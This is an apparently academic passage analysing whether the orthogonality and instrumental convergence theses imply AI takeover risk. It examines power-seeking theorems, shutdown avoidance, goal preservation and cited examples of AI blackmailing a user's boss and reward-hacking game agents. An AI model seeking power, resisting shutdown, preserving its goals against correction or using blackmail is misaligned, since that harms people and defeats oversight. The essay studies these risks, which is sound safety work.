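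Internalism may also provide less motivation than the critic hopes. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines it as a necessary link between a sincere moral judgment and "at least a minimal motivation" to act accordingly. A machine with only minimal concern for people would not be strictly indifferent to them, but it might still override that concern to make paperclips. Ruling out strict indifference therefore doesn't settle whether we would be safe.

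Häggström is sceptical about the Tall Order, but thinks we should give it a probability between zero and one, which leaves some risk of catastrophe. *Superintelligence 9*, a post discussing Bostrom's book, similarly advises proceeding "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true, given the uncertainty and the stakes. But E-possible would justify the same caution. If even one possible superintelligence wouldn't care about us, that is reason enough to take precautions, whether or not a superintelligence could have a goal like counting sand.

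### Does morality come with general learning?

Other critics think that morality and intelligence normally develop together, without claiming that they must. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. Infants learn how objects and people behave by predicting what will happen next and noticing when they are wrong. Railton thinks they use the same general abilities to acquire ethical sensitivity. By age three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. If an AI learned in a similar way, removing its ethical sensitivity might seriously damage the rest of its intelligence.

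Part of Railton's evidence comes from psychopaths, who tend to have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. People with manipulative, "Machiavellian" personalities can do very well by taking advantage of others. But Railton points out that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one, and that the communities that best enlarge their abilities are the least exploitative. For example, self-driving cars would learn faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to outdo the rest. Railton calls the evidence on psychopathy suggestive, states the root connection as an "if", and introduces his closing thoughts on superintelligence with "We can only speculate".

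Dung reads Railton as arguing that a superintelligence would be moral by default, and notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It is also compatible with E-possible, because even if ethical sensitivity is hard to remove, somebody might remove it and still have a very capable machine, or might build one that learns differently. Psychopaths are evidence about what happens when human development goes wrong, but there may be other ways to make a mind.

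Dung adds that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral motivation. This is not enough to answer Railton, who defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity both to detect ethically relevant features and to respond appropriately to them. Someone who noticed that a child was drowning but saw no reason to help would lack the ability to respond appropriately. So if Railton is right about how general intelligence develops, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is less likely.

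Dung argues that undermining orthogonality itself would require showing that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular goals. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward, gives some evidence that abilities don't depend on goals in this way. Researchers can train a system to be good at earning more or less any reward, although it helps if rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether training on more or less any reward could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

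Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a stronger claim about large language models, which learn by predicting human writing. He argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He thinks there is zero probability that such a model, asked for a plan to maximize paperclip production, would suggest using human flesh. If he is right, this would be reassuring about language models, but U and E-possible are about every kind of AI. A probability of zero is also hard to reconcile with his example of a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He wants developers to add guardrails against such behaviour, which suggests that the values in the training text aren't enough to prevent it.

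Heylighen also argues, from how intelligence works in general, that a machine with one rigid goal couldn't tell which possibilities are relevant. There are 10^2000 ways to write a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, too many for any machine to evaluate. Living things cope with this kind of problem because their many values direct their attention to what is relevant. If he is right, the paperclip and pi cells in the superhuman row would both be empty, which would seriously weaken E-possible.

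One of Heylighen's own examples is chess, where he counts about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. Chess programs have a single objective and beat every human while examining only a tiny fraction of these sequences. They use shortcuts to decide which moves to examine, and the shortcuts give no weight to the opponent's happiness. Heylighen could fairly reply that such shortcuts are specific to one kind of problem and that the real world is less tidy. But even if a superintelligence needed a huge variety of shortcuts, it wouldn't follow that any of them had to include concern for people.

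### What only the universal premise provides

Yudkowsky says that orthogonality matters because it supports two claims about policy. The first is that people could build a nice AI, and the second is that they could try and fail, and the AI wouldn't then decide to be nice by itself. E-possible doesn't support the first claim. It is true in the Narrow universe, where every superhuman mind wants paperclips, but no engineering there could produce a superintelligence that cared about us, so the only sensible policy would be not to build one.

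U excludes the Narrow universe because promoting human welfare is one of the goals U covers. E-possible would also exclude it if we added the claim that some superintelligence could have human welfare as its final goal. Together, these two claims assume less than U, and neither requires sand-counters to be possible.

The second policy claim is harder to replace. Suppose engineers try to build an AI that keeps hospital patients healthy, but accidentally build one that wants patients to report as few symptoms as possible, a goal nobody foresaw. A defender of U can say in advance that high intelligence is very likely compatible with whatever goal the engineers produce by mistake. A defender of E-possible who has argued only that a paperclip maximizer is possible can't say this. A critic could accept that argument and still doubt that a superintelligence could want fewer reported symptoms, so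 the defender would have to argue for that goal separately.

Defenders of U therefore don't have to say which goal an AI will have. U doesn't show that the AI would keep its goal, which depends on agents' reasons for resisting changes to what they want. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes an intermediate possibility in which an AI's goal shifts as the AI reflects and can settle only in certain places. Orthogonality suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, and the Tall Order suggests that it would always end up at the one true morality. If there were instead a few dozen places where it could settle, alignment researchers would have to find out which are good for us and start the AI close enough to a good one, and anyone warning of catastrophe would have to say something about where the bad ones are.

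U also provides a reply to people who think a particular goal is too foolish for an intelligent agent. If a critic says that no brilliant machine would devote itself to paperclips, supporting E-possible with the paperclip example assumes what the critic denies. We could use the digits of pi instead, but the critic might find that goal foolish too.

A better answer gives the reasoning behind U, which Yudkowsky traces to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". How many paperclips a plan would produce is a factual question. A machine that carries out whichever plan would produce the most paperclips needs no judgement about whether paperclips are worth making, so its behaviour need not depend on a moral mistake. On this view, the machine doesn't disagree with us about the value of human life, because that question plays no part in its decisions. We therefore can't conclude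 from its behaviour that there are no moral truths.

Unlike a foolish belief, a foolish goal need not make a machine less competent. A machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would make mistakes in engineering, and probably in everything else, but one that wants paperclips can be as good a physicist as anyone, because physics helps it make paperclips. Yudkowsky uses instrumental convergence here to defend orthogonality, so the two theses aren't entirely separate.

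This reasoning doesn't depend on paperclips, so it can support U. Someone defending only E-possible can apply it to a single goal and choose one that sounds less silly, such as becoming more intelligent.

### If human values are the exception

Giving up U would matter most if the goal that turned out to be impossible was the one we want. In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano, who thought human values a likelier exception than paperclips, sketched three ways in which this might happen, while stressing that nobody really knows:

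- A powerful mind may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread at the expense of its overall goal. Suppressing them takes constant effort. A system that simply wants to expand its own influence could spend less effort on this and let its character drift.
- Some useful algorithms may work by optimizing what the system senses. Turning them towards goals in the outside world might always use up part of the system's resources.
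- A system's goals may have to shape its smaller decisions as well as its overall plans. Complicated goals would then be more expensive to pursue than simple ones.

The third possibility would put human values at a disadvantage to paperclips, because human values are much more complicated. The first two would put paperclips at a disadvantage too, but they would provide another example that makes E-possible true, such as an agent that wants only to expand its influence. So E-possible would still hold even if the disadvantage were large enough to make U false.

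Christiano thought the only robust argument for orthogonality was that it probably holds for agents with unlimited computing power, which doesn't show that real agents could pursue every goal efficiently. He didn't consider the disagreement especially important, though he said it might make him more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about controlling AI, and that his optimism came from his faith in humanity and the AI community. Someone who shares his doubts can drop the universal premise and still warn about indifferent machines, but then needs a separate reason to think that a machine that cares about us could compete with indifferent ones.

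## Does the existential premise with instrumental convergence entail a danger?

The existential premise and instrumental convergence together entail a danger if every capable agent seeks power, but not if only most of them do. Suppose somebody builds a machine that gives human welfare no weight, and that capable agents usually try to gain resources and protect themselves. It doesn't follow that this machine will do so, because it might be one of the unusual agents that don't. The derivations that follow use well-known patterns of inference, but they are a reconstruction and not anyone's published proof.

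### If every capable agent seeks power

Write Seeks(a) for "agent a seeks power", where power includes resources and survival, and read the arrow as "if … then". The strongest version of the argument is:

∀a (Capable(a) → Seeks(a))

∃a (Capable(a) and Indifferent(a))

Therefore ∃a (Indifferent(a) and Seeks(a))

We can check this by calling the indifferent agent Clip. Clip is capable, and every capable agent seeks power, so Clip seeks power. Clip is also indifferent, so at least one indifferent agent seeks power, whatever else is true of Clip's goal.

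This is a classical syllogism, traditionally called Datisi. *First notions of logic (preparatory to the study of geometry)* (De Morgan, 1839) explains such arguments with shapes. Here, a circle contains all the capable agents, a triangle all the indifferent agents and a square all the power-seekers. To conclude that part of the triangle is inside the square, we need the whole circle to be inside one of those two shapes and at least part of it inside the other. The claim that every capable agent seeks power puts the whole circle inside the square.

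On the actual reading, the argument is about agents that somebody builds, and it works as it stands. On the possible reading, the indifferent agent might never exist, in which case a claim about existing agents wouldn't apply to it. Pfeifer and Kleiter explain in *Syllogistic reasoning with intermediate quantifiers* that modern logic counts "all S are P" as true when there are no S. If there are no superhuman machines, it is true that all superhuman machines seek power, and also true that none do. Neither fact tells us what such a machine would do if it existed.

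So for the possible reading, convergence has to hold in every possible world, which logicians write as □:

□∀a (Capable(a) → Seeks(a))

◇∃a (Capable(a) and Indifferent(a))

Therefore ◇∃a (Indifferent(a) and Seeks(a))

In whichever world contains the indifferent agent, convergence is true as well, so the agent seeks power there.

At best, instrumental convergence holds in worlds whose physics and economics are roughly like ours, not in every logically possible world. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of an agent's goals each time the agent presses it, to illustrate how agents with very different goals could share a reason to do the same thing. But if everyone had such a button, a paperclip maximizer would have little use for metal or energy. The indifferent agent therefore also has to be possible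 in a world roughly like ours.

Some summaries state convergence as a claim about every agent. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, summarizes it as the claim that all superintelligent systems, "no matter what their final goals", are likely to try to acquire as many physical resources as possible. If "likely" applies to each system separately, an indifferent superintelligence would be likely to seek resources. If it means only that a superintelligence picked at random would probably seek them, the claim is about most systems rather than all.

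### If only most goals lead to power-seeking

Most defenders are more cautious. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs to drivers, who have many different destinations but almost all need to refuel sometimes. An exception is someone who buys a car with a full tank, drives it across town once and sells it. If some driver is left-handed, it doesn't follow that some left-handed driver refuels, because the only left-handed driver might be the one who sold the car.

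The same thing can happen with goals. Suppose there are exactly 100 final goals that a capable agent could have, and 90 of them would lead it to seek power. Only one of the 100 is indifferent to human welfare, and it is among the other 10.

| | Leads to power-seeking | Doesn't lead to power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to human welfare | 0 | 1 |
| Gives human welfare some weight | 90 | 9 |

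Most goals could lead to power-seeking, and a capable agent could have an indifferent goal, even if no indifferent agent would seek power. The inference is therefore invalid. Peterson (1993), in *Intermediate Quantifiers for Finch's Proportions*, tests much more complicated arguments the same way, by looking for class sizes that make the premises true and the conclusion false. Pfeifer and Kleiter's catalogue of valid syllogisms, which comes from Peterson's earlier work, includes some that pair "all" with "some" premises and some that pair two "most" premises, but none that pair "most" with "some".

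The numbers in the table are invented, but goals that fit them are easy to think of. One of Sharadin's examples is buying a stick of gum at the corner store right now. An agent with a million dollars would be no more likely to achieve this than an agent with one dollar. If it wanted only the gum, it would give human welfare no weight, however capable it was, and would have no reason to take over the world's resources. The 90 power-seeking goals could all be ambitious kinds of benevolence, such as curing every disease, which would take a lot of money and laboratory space.

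When a generalization has exceptions, the number of cases sure to fit it is the total minus the greatest possible number of exceptions. Pratt-Hartmann, in *No Syllogisms for the Numerical Syllogistic*, gives the example that if at least 13 artists are beekeepers, and at most 3 beekeepers are not carpenters, then at least 10 artists are carpenters. Similarly, if as many as 10 indifferent goals might not lead to power-seeking, we would need 11 indifferent goals to be sure that one of them did. The existential premise guarantees only one indifferent goal, so it works only if there are no exceptions.

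Sharadin correctly points out that a single goal without dangerous consequences wouldn't refute Bostrom, because Bostrom's thesis isn't about every goal. But for the same reason, if we know only that an agent is indifferent, we can't tell whether the thesis applies to it. A defender therefore can't dismiss the gum-buyer as a harmless exception and then assume that the thesis covers whichever indifferent agent we encounter.

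Someone might reply that 90 out of 100 is still alarming, even without a proof. If indifferent goals led to power-seeking as often as other goals, an indifferent agent would have a 90 percent chance of seeking power. But indifference may well affect that chance. Small, quick tasks tend to leave out human welfare and to need few resources. On the other hand, an agent that cared about people might avoid seizing power because people would hate it. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so we can't assume the 90 percent figure applies to indifferent agents.

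Whether the existential premise and instrumental convergence together entail a danger depends on how strong the convergence thesis is, and Tarsney defines three strengths. He imagines an agent with a random goal choosing between two courses of action, one of which gives it more power. Convergence is "weak" if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, "strict" if it is more likely to, and "absolute" if it chooses more power with probability 1. Weak and strict convergence allow exceptions, and an indifferent agent could be one of them.

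A result that holds with probability 1 may not hold for every goal, because a random draw from infinitely many goals can have zero probability of producing any particular one. But Tarsney's proof of absolute convergence applies to every agent that maximizes expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, including a paperclip maximizer. It therefore supplies the "every" premise, but only for choices where one option improves the agent's prospects in every direction with no downside. Tarsney thinks real agents rarely, if ever, face such choices.

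### Choosing an agent that is both

The easiest way to repair the argument is to replace the claim about most goals with an example of one agent that is both indifferent and seeks resources, such as the paperclip maximizer. If such an agent is possible, then an indifferent power-seeker is possible.

The argument then no longer needs the general convergence thesis. Even if 99 of the 100 goals led to modest behaviour, the paperclip goal would still be enough to support the conclusion. To answer this version, a critic has to show that a capable paperclip maximizer is impossible or that it would have no use for more resources, not just that most goals don't lead to power-seeking.

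The danger follows only if a single agent could be indifferent and power-seeking at the same time, in a situation where power is worth seeking. If one possible machine is indifferent and a different one seeks power, that doesn't show that an indifferent power-seeker is possible. A tossed coin could land heads and could land tails, but it can't do both on one toss. Similarly, "a paperclip maximizer could exist" and "power could be worth seeking" don't together imply that a paperclip maximizer could exist in a situation where power is worth seeking.

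Bostrom mentions several circumstances in which an agent might not try to acquire more resources. If it lacks the technology to acquire them easily or turn them into something useful, the gain may not justify the effort. Competitors may already have taken everything within reach. Even a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it cared much less about the future than the present. For example, a machine that cared only about how many paperclips existed one second from now would be unlikely to start by building a mine. So "make paperclips" is shorthand for something like "make as many paperclips as possible over a very long time, starting from a position where more resources would help". I don't see any contradiction in that description, so on the possible reading the repair seems to work.

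On the actual reading, nobody can choose the witness in this way. If the gum-buyer is the only indifferent superintelligence anyone ever builds, E-actual is true, and it doesn't help the defender that someone could have built a paperclip maximizer instead. The defender would have to predict that somebody will build an agent that is both indifferent and power-seeking, which is a stronger claim than E-actual.

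### Counting the goals

Percentages can also guarantee an overlap. Suppose that 60 percent of goals are indifferent and 50 percent lead to power-seeking. Out of 100 goals, only 40 aren't indifferent, so at least 10 of the 50 power-seeking goals must be indifferent. In general, if the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, the overlap is at least as large as the excess.

This calculation gives the minimum overlap, not an estimate of it. With shares of 60 and 50 percent, the overlap could be as high as 50 percent. If both shares were 50 percent, it could be zero.

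The indifferent goals needn't be a majority. Peterson lists this argument form as valid: if almost all M are P and many M are S, then some S are P. Here "many" means roughly that the M that aren't S don't greatly outnumber those that are. If 90 percent of goals lead to power-seeking and 11 percent are indifferent, then some indifferent goals must lead to power-seeking.

Both percentages must be shares of the same class of goals, weighted in the same way. We can't add the share of indifferent goals among all the goals a philosopher can describe to the share of power-seeking goals among those that training tends to produce. The class must also include only goals that capable agents could have. Otherwise, the overlap might contain only goals that no capable agent could pursue.

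Drawing goals at random causes a further problem. One simple method that Tarsney mentions independently assigns each outcome a random utility between 0 and 1, which represents how much the agent wants it. An indifferent agent gives exactly the same utility to two outcomes that differ only in whether people flourish or suffer, but the probability that two independent draws from a continuous range match exactly is zero. The share of strictly indifferent goals is therefore zero, so the two shares can never add up to more than 100 percent. Nearly every agent would care about us at least slightly, and about half would prefer that we suffered.

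This doesn't show that indifferent goals are rare in practice. A measure that favoured goals with short descriptions could give "make paperclips" a sizeable share. But we can't combine a percentage of power-seeking goals calculated over random utilities with a percentage of indifferent goals calculated under that measure. It might help to count nearly indifferent agents too, but then we would need to know how much concern for us an agent must have before it makes a difference.

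Unlike choosing a witness, counting works on the actual reading. If 60 percent of the capable agents that people build are indifferent, and 50 percent of all the capable agents they build seek power, then at least 10 percent are indifferent and seek power. But E-actual guarantees only that at least one capable agent that people build is indifferent, which is a much weaker claim than 60 percent.

### Starting from the universal premise

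U makes every goal in its range available as a witness. To reach an indifferent power-seeker, it needs only one addition, that some goal in that range is both indifferent and power-seeking:

∀g ◇∃a Has(a, g, high)

∃g (Indifferent(g) and □∀a (Has(a, g, high) → Seeks(a)))

Therefore ◇∃a (Indifferent(a) and Seeks(a))

The box again covers only suitable worlds and situations. If paperclips are a goal of the kind the added premise describes, then an agent with that goal is possible by U, and the agent seeks power.

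U and convergence for most goals don't together entail that an indifferent agent seeks power. In the 100-goal example, U is true because every goal is available to a capable agent, yet no indifferent agent seeks power. If we add a suitable indifferent goal, the argument doesn't need most of U. It uses only one of the 100 goals and would work equally well if the other 99 were impossible.

U does give its defender some protection against objections, because they can switch to another goal if a critic rules out paperclips. But U doesn't help on the actual reading, because it doesn't imply E-actual.

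### Bostrom's digits of pi

In the conclusion of his 2012 paper, Bostrom uses orthogonality to argue that people could build a superintelligence that values only calculating digits of pi. He then argues that, in many situations, this agent would have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself and its goals.

This argument uses only one case, an agent that is both indifferent and driven to acquire resources. Orthogonality provides that agent, as in the derivation from U. Bostrom gives three examples, since he puts paperclips and grains of sand in brackets as alternatives to the digits of pi. Counting sand is the weakest, at least if the beach is finite, because the agent could finish, whereas the digits of pi never run out. An agent that had finished counting would need some further reason to keep acquiring resources, such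 as the endless re-checking that Bostrom describes for the agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips.

Bostrom presents the claim about resources as a consequence of the instrumental convergence thesis. But we can't infer it from a thesis about "a wide range" of goals, because calculating pi might be outside the range. We can instead check this goal directly. More computers, running for longer, will produce more digits, and no number of digits would be enough for the agent. The passage is more convincing as an argument about pi than as an application of a general rule.

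Sharadin reads the same passage more generally, and reconstructs it as a valid argument:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Almost whatever a superintelligent agent's goals are, acquiring extreme levels of physical resources would promote them.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, it has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

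This fits Bostrom's wider aim of predicting what a superintelligence would do when we know almost nothing about its goals. But the conclusion isn't specifically about indifferent agents, which could be exceptions to "almost whatever". The gum example counts against the second premise if "extreme" resources are supposed to be better than moderate ones, but not against the pi version, because a pi calculator can always use another computer.

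Sharadin also notes that the reason in the conclusion might be extremely weak, so even a sound argument that an AI has a reason to seek resources wouldn't establish that it will seek them. The inference is stronger for the pi calculator, whose only goal is more digits, but it would still have to decide that seeking resources would produce more digits than any alternative, such as cooperating with us.

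Bostrom allows for this, since his pi calculator turns on us only "if and when" that would yield more digits. He doesn't say that this situation will arise. He concludes that relying on an agent's instrumental reasons to keep it well behaved would be dangerous, and a possible case is enough to support that.

### From seeking power to having it

Which versions work depends on whether the existential premise is about possible agents or actual ones.

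| Added to the existential premise | Possible reading | Actual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Every capable agent seeks power | valid if this covers merely possible agents | valid |
| Most capable agents seek power | invalid | invalid |
| A paperclip maximizer could exist and seek power | valid | invalid unless somebody builds one |
| The indifferent and power-seeking shares exceed 100 percent | valid if we count goals that capable agents could have | valid if we count agents that people build |
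| U, and some indifferent goal leads to power-seeking | valid | invalid |

Where the argument is valid on the possible reading, it shows that an indifferent power-seeker could exist. On the actual reading, it shows that somebody will build one. Neither conclusion implies that the agent will get the power it seeks. For example, a machine might try to buy up the world's steel but fail because its owners have frozen its bank account.

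The argument needs a separate premise to show that a superintelligence seeking power would succeed. In Betz's outline, that premise is that a superintelligence has the intellectual and physical means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Tarsney also separates seeking power from gaining it, and notes that an agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome for a chance at more power. So a machine could rationally try to gain power even if it would probably fail.

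On the possible reading, we could include success in the description of the witness, since a paperclip maximizer that takes over the world seems no less conceivable than one that tries and fails. We can't do that on the actual reading, and adding that most power-seeking superintelligences succeed wouldn't be enough, because E-actual guarantees only one indifferent agent and that agent might be an exception. In Pratt-Hartmann's full example, at most one carpenter is not a dentist, so at least 9 of the original 13 artists are dentists. Each rule that allows exceptions can lower the number of artists guaranteed to be dentists. If there had been only one artist, a single exception to either rule could have meant that no artist was a dentist.

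## How strong an instrumental convergence thesis has been established?

Nobody has shown that most capable agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Researchers have proved more modest results, for example that an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely than not to keep its options open. Most objections to instrumental convergence apply to arguments that don't specify the AI's goals. They are much weaker against an argument about one goal that requires a lot of resources, such as calculating digits of pi.

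### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that writers often treat as one:

- Goal realization: certain things, such as power, would make success more likely for a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

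Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So whether an agent would use an effective means to some of its goals also depends on its other goals.

An agent may not pursue something useful if the drawbacks of getting it are too great. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time and the attempt would probably fail. Some people have replied that the drawbacks of acquiring resources would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already guessing at the agent's desires.

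That is a good answer if we know nothing about the agent. If we know that it wants only digits of pi, we also know that the only drawbacks for it are things that lead to fewer digits. If it stops calculating for ten years to build computers a thousand times as fast, it will make up the lost digits in about four days.

Catastrophic goal pursuit goes further than goal pursuit because it specifies how much power agents would seek. Most people, Thorstad included, hope to be paid every month, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. That is partly because we expect to fail, but also because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling the world. The fact that agents generally like having resources is therefore weak evidence that they would take everything. Yet Thorstad finds that many recent definitions of instrumental convergence, including Dung's, state only goal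 realization. Anyone who predicts a takeover from such a definition still has to defend two steps, from goal realization to goal pursuit and from there to catastrophic goal pursuit.

An argument about the pi calculator has to defend the same steps, but for only one agent instead of a wide range of them. This is easier because the pi calculator has no scruples to weigh against computing more digits, and no amount of computing power would be enough for it. It is a separate question how little an agent with mixed goals would have to care about people before it behaved the same way.

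### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to prove a convergence thesis. It studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions.

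A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent can go left into room A, where it stays forever, or go right and choose between rooms B and C, where it also stays forever. The agent maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only the reward in its final room matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the rooms.

| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Best choice |
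|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases, because going left is best only if A has the highest reward. Going right also gives the agent more power, since the best room it can reach is worth 2⅔ on average, compared with 2 on the left. If the right-hand path led to 99 rooms, going left would be best in only one case in a hundred.

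The general proof depends on symmetry. In any case where left is better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better. Each case that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so right is better in at least as many cases as left. In this example it is better in more, because there are two further cases in which C has the highest reward. Turner and colleagues prove that a similar result holds whenever one set of final states contains a relabelled copy of another and the sets are suitably separate.

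Shutdown is like room A, since an agent that has shut down can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts can kill the player. Dying leads straight to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. For most reward functions, the optimal policy avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

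"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling a given reward function's numbers among the states, with each shuffle counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. Although they also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, they suspect that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

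The four in six is a share of the possible reward functions, so it doesn't predict what robots will do. Suppose a company trains a thousand robots at this fork and rewards all of them most for resting in room A. If the training works, every robot goes left, and the table is still correct. To predict what the robots will do, we need to know how the company chooses rewards and what the robots learn from them.

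Turner and colleagues proved their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, although they expected the main conclusions to generalize. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that trained agents may be far from optimal, and extend the approach to various other decision-makers, including ones that learn from their environment. This makes the theory more realistic about how agents choose, but we still need to know which goals training will give them.

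### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad argues that this theorem doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. An AI could resist shutdown without trying to disempower humanity, though resistance would make an AI that was already trying to do so harder to stop. Power in the theorem's sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent might want it in order to save the whales.

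Turner and colleagues come closer to describing a catastrophe when they conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't prove this, and say that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, so even the link between power and optimal behaviour has exceptions.

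Thorstad also shows that this majority is easy to reverse. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Similarly, if we divide room A at the fork into three rooms, going left is best in three fifths of the possible orderings, although nothing outside room A has changed.

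If most agents would go to Dreamland, we could make them safe by offering it. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. A defender could reply that staying switched on leads to outcomes that differ in ways agents care about, while Dreamland doesn't. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

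Another of Thorstad's examples is about where values come from. He can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. We could add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions, and in 18 of them the action he values most is a crime. But listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal. He has his values because of his upbringing and his ability to learn about right and wrong, and a superintelligence might also have learned its values in a way that makes the other assignments unlikely.

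This is a convincing objection to reading the vote as a probability. But it isn't evidence about how well AI training works, and poor training could produce a bad set of values even if a random shuffle never would.

None of this matters much for the pi calculator, because its goal is fixed. That is like knowing which row of the table we are in, so we don't need to count the other rows. The pi calculator would go to Dreamland only if it could calculate more digits there.

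### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow approaches the question through decision theory, imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we draw at random. A number for each possible world represents how well that world would satisfy Sia. The draw has to meet three conditions:

- we expect the same average satisfaction from every world;
- values above and below that average are equally likely;
- learning how much Sia likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

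Sia then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. In the main version of the model, a world includes what Sia does as well as what happens afterwards, so Sia can have preferences about its own actions. It might love digits of pi and prefer not to stop calculating them to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow doesn't want to rule this out in advance.

If Sia, whose values are random, has a single decision to make, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, if its only options are to seize resources or leave them alone, the odds are even. When there are more than two options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases, partly by assuming that the random values follow a bell curve.

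One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the value of each world is set by the roll of a die, an act that could lead to any of several hundred worlds has an expected value close to 3.5. If each of Sia's two other acts is certain to lead to a particular world, the unpredictable act is best only if both of those worlds roll 3 or lower, which happens a quarter of the time. This bias isn't obviously a reason to seek technology or greater intelligence. Sia may not know what it would choose after improving its own mind, so the improvement could leave more to chance.

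Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that Sia can win one of ten prizes, and each day it must take that day's prize or wait for the next. It has only a 10 percent chance of liking the first prize best, so it will probably wait. This is the same reasoning as at the fork, but Gallow shows that it doesn't always favour survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing allows more plans, so a Sia that sticks to its plans will probably play, despite the one-in-six risk of death.

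Sia's last bias is towards keeping its present desires, which Bostrom also predicted. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and that changing its desires now would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it could still choose either, so there are three possible endings, one if Sia changes its desires and two if it doesn't. When the values of the three endings come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three, just as the agent at the fork goes right in four cases out of six. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. This is compatible with Gallow's result, which only concerns how likely each choice is.

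Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: survival, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. The biases that do exist may be small. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either. It is also unclear whether the biases would lead Sia to attack us. Humans might threaten its future choices, but having other agents around also gives it decisions to make, and nobody can easily predict how humanity would respond to an attack. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

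The model's least realistic assumption is that the values of different worlds are unrelated. A paperclip maximizer would like a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as one with a million and one. Goals that we can describe in a few words usually have this kind of orderly pattern, but random draws would hardly ever produce it. If real AIs have such goals, the model's odds could be too high or too low. When readers criticized an online draft of the paper, then called *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow asked them which other distribution they would use. Anyone who claims that most goals lead to power-seeking needs an answer, but a claim about the pi goal alone doesn't require one, because it involves no random draw.

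One of Gallow's results gives some support to an argument about a single goal. In decisions of this kind, for every act available to Sia, infinitely many sets of desires would make that act better than all the alternatives. If Sia is able to exterminate humanity for its atoms, some possible desires would make that its best option. But the proof uses an agent that likes worlds in which it performs the act, so it doesn't show that extermination would be a good means to anything else. To show that, we need a goal like calculating pi.

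Gallow also proves that when Sia has n acts to choose from, she has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. If one of four available acts would destroy humanity, the chance that she chooses it is at least 12.5 percent. With 20 acts, the minimum is only about one in half a million, though the real chance could be much higher. So a critic can use this model to deny that catastrophe is the default outcome, but not to show that Sia would be safe.

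### More resources than what?

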